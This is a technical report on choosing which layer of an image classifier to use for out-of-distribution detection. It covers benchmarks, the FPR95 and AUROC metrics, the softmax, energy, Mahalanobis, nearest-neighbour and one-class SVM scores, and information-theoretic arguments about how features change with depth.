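# Choosing the feature layer for out-of-distribution detection

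## Out-of-distribution detection and the layers of a classifier

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model does not come from the distribution of its training data. A classifier cannot do this on its own, because it has to assign every input to one of the classes it learned. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, give the example of a vehicle classifier that receives an image of a person on a recumbent bicycle. If the training images contained no such bicycle, the network may label the rider a car. The network's confidence is a poor indicator that an input is out of distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on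 handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the task's name.

The usual remedy is to attach a detector to the classifier. The detector computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Inputs with scores on one side of the threshold count as in-distribution (ID), and those on the other side count as OOD, or outliers. A post-hoc detector works on a trained classifier without changing its weights, which matters when the network was expensive to train.

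The score can be computed from any of the network's intermediate results. Guglielmo and Masana (2025) observe in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most methods use the last two, the penultimate layer and the logits. Training shaped both to distinguish the known classes, such as cars, trucks and buses. Detecting an object that belongs to none of them, such as a recumbent bicycle, is a different problem, which raises the question of which layer a detector should use.

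### One image through the network

The ResNet, a family of convolutional networks that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced, is a common test bed. Its 18-layer version takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 64 small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Four blocks of further convolutional layers follow. Each new block after the first halves the height and width of the maps and doubles their number:

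| Output of | Size of each map | Number of maps (channels) | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 |
| Block 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 100,352 |
| Block 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 50,176 |
| Block 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 25,088 |

The network then replaces each of the last 512 maps by its average. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step, global average pooling, as a substitute for large fully connected layers. It preserves how strongly a pattern occurs in the image and discards where. What remains is a vector $h$ of 512 numbers, the penultimate layer. A linear layer, often called the head, turns $h$ into one number per class, the logit

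$$z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c,$$

where the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$ belong to class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A detector that reads an earlier block usually averages the channels too. Abdelzad and colleagues take the mean absolute value of each map. For a map $f_k$ of width $w$ and height $h'$ this is

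$$q_k = \frac{1}{w\,h'}\sum_{i,j}\lvert f_{ijk}\rvert .$$

Taking the absolute value has no effect at the end of a ResNet block, because the block's last operation sets negative numbers to zero. Averaging reduces the first block's output from 200,704 numbers to 64. Without averaging, many detectors would have to fit a boundary in a space with far more dimensions than there are training images.

Networks called ResNet can differ considerably in size. The 2015 paper's version for 32-pixel images has three groups of layers and ends in 64 maps of 8 by 8, so its penultimate vector has 64 numbers, while ResNet-18's has 512. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector. These vectors pass through the layers together with one extra vector, the class token, whose final state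 enters the head in place of the pooled feature maps.

### Kinds of shift and the benchmark images

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two ways test data can differ from training data. A semantic shift introduces a new class, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, so none of the classifier's labels is correct. A covariate shift changes the appearance of a known class but not its label, as when a cat appears in a noisy photograph or a cartoon. Both shifts often occur at once.

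Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. The usual starting point is a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes including airplanes, birds and trucks. For this classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because its hundred classes are different but its pictures also show single objects, such as apples and bottles. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many later papers follow, groups the datasets this way because SVHN's digits differ in meaning from CIFAR-10's objects and the images also differ in their low-level statistics.

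The second ground makes far-OOD tests ambiguous. A detector can separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 by colour and texture alone, without detecting that the images show house numbers rather than vehicles or animals. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, criticises early experiments for this reason, since their outliers were often so easy that a superficial difference between datasets was enough to identify them.

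Zhang and colleagues use these test sets:

| Training data (ID) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of those classes, and Tiny ImageNet is another 200-class subset with smaller images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. Older papers also use LSUN and iSUN, two scene datasets.

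ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, so it is hard to say which outliers are close to them in meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet outliers by how well existing detectors detected them. As a result, "near" in the lower half of the table means little more than "hard for the detectors tried so far". *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the near and far bins with subsets graded by their degree of semantic and covariate shift, which seems a better fit because both kinds of shift are continuous.

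Building such a benchmark involves cleaning the outlier sets. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has almost none. An outlier set that contains images of known classes does not meet this definition, so they removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because of overlap with CIFAR. They also set aside separate outliers for tuning, with classes that do not appear in the test outliers, because several earlier papers had reported inflated results from detectors tuned on the test outliers. Choosing the feature layer on the test outliers can inflate results in the same way.

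Detecting a shift is a different goal from classifying correctly under it. A good classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a dog as a dog, an ability researchers call OOD generalisation. Whether a detector should flag the photograph depends on what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID because its label is a known one, although a literal reading of their definition might exclude a heavily blurred image. Every current approach had marked difficulty in their "full-spectrum" test, which includes such images in the ID set. *DisCoPatch* (2025) instead treats detecting corrupted images as a separate task, alongside near-OOD and far-OOD detection. A layer that responds strongly to blur will therefore look bad under the first protocol and good under the second. Hendrycks and Gimpel also distinguish OOD detection from error detection, the task of predicting that the classifier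 will mislabel an ordinary ID image.

### Measuring a detector

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, with ID inputs as the positives, and lower is better. For example, if a tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 950 of 1,000 ID images, and it also accepts 200 of 1,000 outliers, the FPR95 is 20%. Setting the threshold requires only ID data, so a user without outliers can set it the same way.

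The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it is the fraction of pairs of one ID image and one outlier in which the ID image has the more ID-like score. With 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers, there are a million pairs, so if the ID image has the more ID-like score in 900,000 of them, the AUROC is 90%. A score that separates the two sets perfectly has an AUROC of 100%, and a score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%. An AUROC well below 50% means that the score carries information but tends to rate outliers as more ID-like than ID images.

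Zhang and colleagues treat outliers, rather than ID images, as the positive class. This doesn't change the AUROC, because reversing both the labels and the scores keeps every correctly ranked pair correctly ranked. But FPR95 becomes the share of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers. The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector, so values are comparable only between papers that use the same convention. All FPR95 values given here take ID as positive.

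Neither measure depends on how rare outliers are in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, the detector with an FPR95 of 20% catches 80 of them but also rejects 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so about six in seven of its alarms are false.

### Five scores

The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x).$$

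The maximum softmax probability is computed from the logits. The network should assign a lower maximum probability to an input that belongs to none of its classes. This probability is unreliable as an absolute measure of confidence, as the 91% on random noise shows, but it often ranks ID inputs above outliers. With CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of scenes as outliers, the average maximum probability on the outliers was 72%, but the AUROC was 95%. Li and colleagues, who strongly criticize the whole approach, found in 2025 that such simple scores still tend to perform about as well as newer ones.

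The energy score also reads the logits and uses them differently. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_c e^{z_c/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature, commonly 1. Low energy indicates an ID input, so the score is $-E(x)$. It behaves like a smoothed maximum of the logits. The difference from softmax lies in the overall level: adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were and raises $-E$ by 10. Liu and colleagues make the relation exact. At $T=1$,

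$$\log \max_c p_c(x) = E(x) + \max_c z_c(x).$$

On ID inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so part of the signal cancels when the two terms are added. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN received nearly the same maximum probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

Averaged over six outlier sets, the energy score lowered the FPR95 of their CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. Against SVHN, the FPR95 fell less, from 48% to 36%, and the AUROC dropped from 91.9% to 91.0%, which shows that the two measures can rank detectors differently. *TriScore* (2026) builds on the energy score but first subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes receive systematically larger logits whatever the image.

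The Mahalanobis distance leaves the logits for the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class over the training images, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their class means. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class:

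$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction of feature space by the spread of the training data along it. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance in a direction where features have a standard deviation of 10, but adds 100 where the standard deviation is 0.1. An outlier thus stands out if it differs from its nearest class in a direction where ID images hardly vary. Lee and colleagues use the penultimate layer in the basic version and sum weighted scores from several layers in a fuller one. The method assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape.

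Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on penultimate features and rejected it. Their own score does without it. They scale every feature vector to unit length, $u = h/\lVert h\rVert_2$, and measure the distance from the test image to its $k$-th nearest training image:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert u - u_{(k)}\rVert_2 .$$

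For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used the 512 numbers of ResNet-18's penultimate layer and $k=50$, so an image scores as ID when at least fifty training images lie close to it. The threshold again comes from ID data alone, and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same recipe. On one CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five outlier sets, including SVHN (9% against 28%), but its average was worse because it did very poorly on the other two, including Places365 (84% against 48%). Since the better score depended on the outlier set even with the same network, any claim that one way of reading a network is best should be treated with caution.

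A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training data. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region such that a new point from the same distribution falls outside it with at most a chosen probability $\nu$. Applied to features, the score is

$$S_{\text{SVM}}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(h_i, h) - \rho,$$

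where the kernel $K$ measures the similarity between the new feature vector and the training vector $h_i$, the weights $\alpha_i$ differ from zero for only some of the training points, and the offset $\rho$ places the boundary at a score of zero. *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine* (2016) describes $\nu$ as an upper bound on the fraction of outliers in training. Abdelzad and colleagues set it to 0.001, which for CIFAR-10 allows at most 50 of the 50,000 training images to fall outside. This score has no customary layer. Abdelzad and colleagues fitted it to an early one, which they chose with the help of sample outliers.

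Only the maximum softmax probability needs class probabilities. The two distances and the support vector machine need only a vector for each image, so they work on the output of any block. Energy does too, since Guglielmo and Masana apply the same formula to hidden activations, with units in place of classes. The choice of layer is therefore largely separate from the choice of score, although most papers that propose a detector choose both together.

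### What the layers are called

Papers name the last layers inconsistently. Lee and colleagues call the penultimate output the "final features". *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) uses "pre-logits" for the same vector. Abdelzad and colleagues first say that the single-layer Mahalanobis detector uses features from before the logits layer, but shortly afterwards describe the same detector's features as "in the logits layer". "Last layer" can mean the final linear layer, its output, or the vector that enters it.

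In this report, the penultimate layer is the vector that enters the final linear layer, and the logits are that linear layer's output. A block is a group of convolutional layers that counts as one step of depth. Blocks near the image are early, and blocks near the logits are late. In ResNet-18, the penultimate layer has 512 numbers, each the average of one channel in the fourth and final block. The last-but-one block is the third, which has 256 channels, so a paper that recommends this block is not recommending the penultimate layer.

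## What it means for a layer to separate in-distribution from outlier inputs

A layer can separate in-distribution (ID) inputs from outliers in three senses. The difference is *retained* if some function of the layer's features, however complicated, tells the two groups apart. It is *decodable* if a detector trained on labelled ID inputs and outliers can distinguish them. It is *detectable* if a detector fitted only to ID inputs gives the two groups different scores. A user without sample outliers benefits only from a detectable difference, but much of the evidence about layers concerns decodable ones. Many disputes come from treating these properties as the same.

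### Retained, decodable, detectable

Whether a layer retains the difference between in-distribution and outlier inputs is hard to measure. A detector that works proves that the difference is there, but if it fails, a better detector might still have worked. Researchers usually use a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the features of one layer while the network is left unchanged. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), which studies how well hidden layers classify corrupted images, also uses a probe with a hidden layer of 512 units, because it may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot.

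A linear probe can completely miss a difference that another kind of probe detects. Suppose the feature is a single number, the two known classes follow $N(-5,1)$ and $N(5,1)$, and the outliers follow $N(0,1)$. A linear probe can only rank inputs from left to right, and half of the ID inputs lie on each side of the outliers, so its AUROC is 50%. The distance to the nearest class mean has an AUROC of 99.9% and needs no outliers for fitting.

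With real networks the probe usually does better than the detectors, often by a wide margin. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, trained a linear probe on the features of a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet-1K, using half of each outlier set and an equal number of ImageNet images. They also ran ten post-hoc detectors on the same network. The last column gives the best of the ten for each outlier set:

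| Outliers | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| NINCO | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Textures | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| iNaturalist | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.5% | 58.9% |

On SSB-hard the gap is almost 20 points. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that better detectors are possible, since the features evidently contain a difference that current detectors miss. The last row is a reason for caution, because the probe also does better than chance on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs of the same thousand classes. Since there are no new classes to detect there, probes may rely partly on differences in how datasets were collected.

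Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a linear reader of the penultimate features reached an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached 63.5%. The gap was smaller for a vision transformer on the same two datasets.

Detectability depends on the detector and its reference data as well as on the layer, as an experiment in the same paper shows. Balachandran treated a class, or a group of classes, on which the network had been trained as the "outlier". When the detector's ID sample included images of the "outlier", the better of the two distance scores had an AUROC between 25% and 78% over 20 such settings. After Balachandran removed those images from the sample, the range was 81% to 100%. The network, the layer and the test images were the same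 both times, and the linear reader scored at least 96% throughout.

Decodability depends on the outliers used for training. Abdelzad and colleagues point out that a two-class detector would need samples from all OOD distributions to learn its task well. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "outlier" class. The network then classified bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

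### The best possible detector cannot improve with depth

Let $P_\ell$ and $Q_\ell$ be the distributions of the complete output of layer $\ell$ for ID inputs and for outliers. A natural measure of how far they differ is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\ell,Q_\ell)=\sup_A\,\bigl[P_\ell(A)-Q_\ell(A)\bigr],$$

where $A$ ranges over all regions of feature space that a detector might accept as ID. For a given region, $P_\ell(A)$ is the true positive rate and $Q_\ell(A)$ the false positive rate. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and 20% of outliers proves that the distance is at least 0.75. The data processing inequality states that if the next layer computes its output from this one alone, then

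$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\ell+1},Q_{\ell+1})\le \mathrm{TV}(P_\ell,Q_\ell).$$

Any detector that uses the features of layer $\ell+1$ can be turned into one that uses the features of layer $\ell$ by applying layer $\ell+1$ first. The new detector gives every input the same score as the original, so any separation achievable at the later layer is also achievable at the earlier one. This holds at every threshold, so the highest attainable AUROC cannot increase with depth.

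Transforming data can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two distributions (*Fano's inequality for random variables*, 2017). *Detecting Correlations with Little Memory and Communication* (2018) gives both this result and a version for mutual information. The version for two distributions is more convenient here because it does not require deciding how common outliers are. In *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018) apply the idea to the successive layers of a network and argue that convolution and pooling generally lose information.

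In a ResNet, the inequality applies to the outputs of whole blocks. Within a block, shortcut connections carry earlier activations past some layers, so the next step may receive more than the output of a single convolution.

### Why practical detectors can still improve

Although the best possible detector cannot gain from depth, a real detector may, because nobody knows the best detector for pixels and a real one has to learn from limited data. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found the same effect in ordinary classification. They trained linear probes to predict the ImageNet class from different depths of a ResNet-50. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first residual unit to 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the class, but the later layers represent the existing information in a form that a linear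 classifier can use.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a version of this for two groups that follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The best classifier, which knows both distributions, can never gain from processing. A realistic classifier has to estimate each group's mean from $N$ examples and then assigns an input to the nearer mean. In $d$ dimensions, its probability of error is approximately

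$$\hat p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt S}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N}+\frac{d}{4SN^2}+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $S$ is the squared ratio of the distance between the means to $2\sigma$. Suppose that the means are four standard deviations apart, so $S=4$, and that there are ten examples per group. With 512 dimensions the error is about 24%. If a processing step reduces the features to 64 dimensions and preserves the distance between the means, the error falls to about 8%. The best classifier makes 2.3% errors in both cases. Removing dimensions helped only because the estimated means were noisy in all of them.

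A trained network might provide such a processing step for an OOD detector by discarding variation in lighting or position that would otherwise add noise. But it may not preserve the direction in which outliers differ, because it is trained only to separate the known classes. The procedure in Turgeman and Tirer's proof finds the right direction from unlabelled data drawn from both groups, which for OOD detection would mean a sample that includes outliers.

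### Averaged features are a different case

The inequality does not rank the channel averages that most detectors read from hidden blocks. In ResNet-18, block 4 computes its output from the complete 14 by 14 maps of block 3, not from their 256 averages. The averages of block 4 can therefore differ between in-distribution and outlier inputs even when the averages of block 3 do not.

For example, suppose a channel has four positions in a row. One image produces the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and another produces 1, 1, 0, 0, so both average 0.5. The next layer subtracts from each of the first three values the value to its right, and sets negative results to zero. The first image then gives 1, 0, 1, with an average of 2/3, and the second gives 0, 1, 0, with an average of 1/3. The averages now differ because the filter's output depends on how the values were arranged.

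This also complicates Alain and Bengio's result, because their ResNet-50 probes read pooled channels. Some of the improvement with depth may occur because pooling removed information from the early layers, as well as because the later layers represent information in a more convenient form. Vision transformers raise a similar problem because the class token at one layer depends on all the image patches at the layer before, so successive states of the token alone do not form a chain.

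The inequality implies that the logits contain no more information about whether an input is an outlier than the penultimate layer does, because they are computed from the penultimate vector alone and cannot recover a difference it has lost. The same is true of any block's complete feature maps and everything computed after them, but detectors seldom use the complete maps.

### An example with two coordinates

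A feature vector with two independent coordinates illustrates the difference between retention and detectability. The first coordinate, $h_1$, tells the known classes apart. It follows $N(0,100)$, with a standard deviation of 10, for both ID inputs and outliers. The second, $h_2$, does not help classification, but it follows $N(0,1)$ for ID inputs and $N(3,1)$ for outliers.

A detector that knew about $h_2$ would use it alone and have an AUROC of $\Phi(3/\sqrt2)$, or 98.3%. A detector fitted to ID data has no reason to prefer $h_2$, or to expect outliers at $+3$ and not at $-3$. For simplicity, let it treat the ID data as a single cloud centred on zero. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then $h_1^2/100+h_2^2$, which gives an AUROC of

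$$1-\tfrac12 e^{-9/4}\approx 94.7\%.$$

The squared Euclidean distance is $h_1^2+h_2^2$. Here the large but irrelevant variation of $h_1$ swamps $h_2$, and the AUROC is only about 56%.

If a later layer multiplies $h_2$ by 0.1, the shift shrinks from 3 to 0.3 and the standard deviation on ID data shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The Mahalanobis distance, refitted to the new features, divides by this smaller standard deviation, so every input gets the same score as before. The Euclidean distance does not divide by the standard deviation. If the layer instead multiplies $h_2$ by zero, the features of ID inputs and outliers have the same distribution and no detector can separate them.

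| Effect on $h_2$ | Detector that knows to use $h_2$ | Mahalanobis | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.3% | 94.7% | 55.7% |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 98.3% | 94.7% | 50.1% |
| Multiplied by 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Mahalanobis result requires the exact covariance. In practice, people often stabilise the estimate by *shrinkage*, which mixes it with a covariance that has the same variance in every direction. If that second covariance has a weight of 1%, the Mahalanobis AUROC on the features with the reduced $h_2$ is about 59%. Strong compression can therefore make a difference undetectable in practice well before removing it entirely. Neural collapse, which shrinks the penultimate features of each class towards a point, is one reason to worry about such compression.

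Balachandran writes the comparison in a general form. If the outliers' mean differs from the ID mean by $\Delta_i$ along a direction in which the variance is $\lambda_i$, the squared separation is

$$\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^2}{\lambda_i}\quad\text{(Mahalanobis)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \Delta_i^2\quad\text{(Euclidean)}.$$

In the example, the scaling leaves the Mahalanobis sum at 9 but reduces the Euclidean sum from 9 to 0.09. The Mahalanobis distance is not always better, though. If outliers differ mainly in directions of large variance, dividing by the variance gives more weight to directions that contain mostly noise. Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour in ResNet-50 features from ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions equally, the fit to the ID data worsened but the detection of new classes improved.

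Irrelevant coordinates lower the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC even when the covariance is estimated perfectly. With $h_1$ in the vector, the AUROC was 94.7%. With 511 such coordinates beside $h_2$, matching the 512 dimensions of ResNet-18's penultimate layer, it falls to about 58%. A detector that used only $h_2$ would still have an AUROC of 98.3%.

### Li and colleagues' experiments on features

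Li and colleagues measured both kinds of failure, missing differences and differences obscured by irrelevant features, in four networks trained on ImageNet-1K: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. Their outliers came from iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from other ImageNet categories that do not overlap in meaning with the thousand training categories.

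For each network and outlier set, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on both ID and OOD features and tested it on unseen images. They attribute the oracle's shortfall from 100% to *indistinguishable features*, where the network never learned what sets the outliers apart. On the harder outliers, the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD images. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data, it fell over 5 points short on ImageNet-OOD.

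One experiment tested how much irrelevant features hurt the Mahalanobis detector by giving it some of the oracle's knowledge. It ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on ID and OOD features together, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. Pooling the two groups adds variance along directions where their means differ, so the analysis tends to keep those directions. Using only the kept components raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the ordinary detector and the oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from measuring distance along unhelpful directions.

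With ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist markedly worse. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two detectors designed to suppress irrelevant directions using in-distribution data alone, improved detection of ImageNet-OOD with the ResNets. With the transformers, they had little effect or made detection worse.

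A network may fail to learn features that its training task doesn't require, even if they are needed to detect outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which can be told apart without any feature that separates cats from dogs. The network classified 95% of test images correctly. But when it was given images of dogs, their features lay almost entirely on top of the cats' in a plot of the first two principal components, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

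### Is the approach misconceived?

Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on in-distribution data to detect outliers is fundamentally flawed. They argue that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are unusual, when they should test whether the input comes from another distribution. They raise a related objection to using logits, because uncertainty about which known label is correct does not necessarily mean the input is an outlier.

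The failed transfer is good evidence for part of this. Balachandran makes the same point formally. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to ID data responds to how far outliers lie from that data, in units of its spread, and cannot give extra weight to the direction in which they lie. But this limit would apply to any detector that has only ID data, whatever its inputs, including raw pixels or features from a network trained on another task. It is therefore a stronger objection to any claim to detect all outliers than to classifiers in particular.

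A detector that answers a different question can still be useful. In the measurements by Long and colleagues, the best detector reached 97.9% on iNaturalist without having seen any outliers, because the iNaturalist images had unusual features. "Misconceived" seems fair for trying to find dogs with the airplane, cat and truck network, but too strong for outliers that differ from the training data in ways the network has learned to represent.

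Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall "irreducible", which is also too strong. Their oracle is linear, and the example of outliers between two classes shows that a linear oracle can fail where an ordinary distance score succeeds. The shortfall therefore estimates what a linear oracle cannot find. The dog experiment has a similar gap, because a plot of the two directions of greatest variance would not reveal a difference along a direction of small variance, like $h_2$ after its reduction, and Li and colleagues report no oracle for this network. They show that the difference was not detectable with the Mahalanobis distance, and make it plausible that it was hardly decodable.

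The most important limitation for choosing a layer is that all these features come from the penultimate layer. People can tell cats from dogs in the same photographs, so the pixels contain the difference. If the penultimate vector has lost it, some earlier stage must still have had it. The data processing inequality guarantees that the complete maps of an earlier block retain at least as much information as the penultimate vector, so missing information could cause less error there. The experiments don't show how much less, and averaging the maps might remove the advantage.

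Irrelevant features could be a worse problem in earlier layers, which respond to colour, texture and position as well as to objects. An early block might retain the difference between a dog and a cat, but have it obscured by variation in these other features. The same variation can help detect far-OOD inputs such as SVHN's house numbers. Guglielmo and Masana used an oracle to choose layers and found hidden layers that detect outliers better than the logits. The best layer changed with the outliers, much as the best principal components did for Li and colleagues.

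There is some evidence that earlier layers contain more information about unfamiliar classes. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, then trained linear probes to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The best layer for this was usually before the final stretch of the network, where features become strongly compressed. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) describes a network for 32-pixel images in which probe accuracy on unfamiliar datasets declined from layer 9 onwards, while accuracy on the training classes reached 95% of its final value only at layer 14.

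These probes had labels for the new classes and learned to tell them from one another. An OOD detector has to tell all of them from the known classes, without those labels. The results make it likely that the last layers discard information that would help with some outliers, but the probes only measure what can be decoded with labels. Finding out whether a detector fitted to ID data can use the earlier layers requires testing such detectors at those layers.

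## Why the penultimate layer can lose the difference

The usual explanation for a penultimate layer that fails to separate outliers from in-distribution (ID) inputs has four steps:

1. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, falls only when the network separates the known classes better.
2. A feature that all the known classes share does not help to separate them, so training does nothing to preserve it.
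3. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, shrinks whatever the loss does not preserve.
4. An outlier that differs from the training data only in such a feature therefore lands among the ID inputs.

Suppose a network learns to classify microscope images of tissue stained pink and purple. Colour doesn't help distinguish the tissue types, so the network may learn to ignore it and then classify a grey chest X-ray as one of them.

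### How well each step holds

For an image of class $y$ the loss is $-\log p_y$. Its gradient with respect to the penultimate vector $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_c (p_c-t_c)\,w_c,$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The coefficients add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to one, so the gradient is a combination of differences between the classes' weight vectors. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences. In ResNet-18, the loss therefore pushes the 512-dimensional feature vector in at most nine directions at any given moment. The features still change in the other 503 directions, but only as a side effect of changes to the earlier weights.

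Training may not ignore every feature the classes share, because some are useful in combination with others. For example, the brightness of the microscope's lamp may vary from slide to slide. Brightness alone does not predict the tissue type, but subtracting it may make another measurement more reliable, in which case the network would respond to brightness.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, derive the effect of regularisation in a linear model. The input is $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction in which the classes differ, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The features are $h = Ax$, and training minimises

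$$\mathbb E\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert_2^2+\lVert A\rVert_F^2\right).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for two classes, and the second is the penalty on large weights. Weights that respond to directions orthogonal to $a$ add to the penalty without helping to predict $y$, so the best $A$ has none. If an outlier differs from an ID input by $\delta$ orthogonal to $a$, then $A\delta=0$ and the two inputs have identical features.

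The derivation works only if the variation along $a$ is unrelated to the variation in other directions, and the lamp is a counterexample. With two measurements $x_1=y+s$ and $x_2=s$, the difference $x_1-x_2$ equals the label exactly, so the best features do respond to $x_2$. In real networks, data augmentation can work alongside the penalty, since random cropping and colour changes during training push the network to ignore position and colour.

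The same group had earlier made a stronger claim. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network trained on one kind of image discards all information about "domain features", which show what kind of image it is. The proof assumes that training minimises $I(x;h)-\beta I(h;y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, which penalises any information the features retain about the input. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such penalty, and the paper acknowledges that real networks may compress less. Mutual information is also an average over the training distribution. If every training image has the same colour cast, the features contain no information about colour cast on those images, however the network would respond to an image with a different cast.

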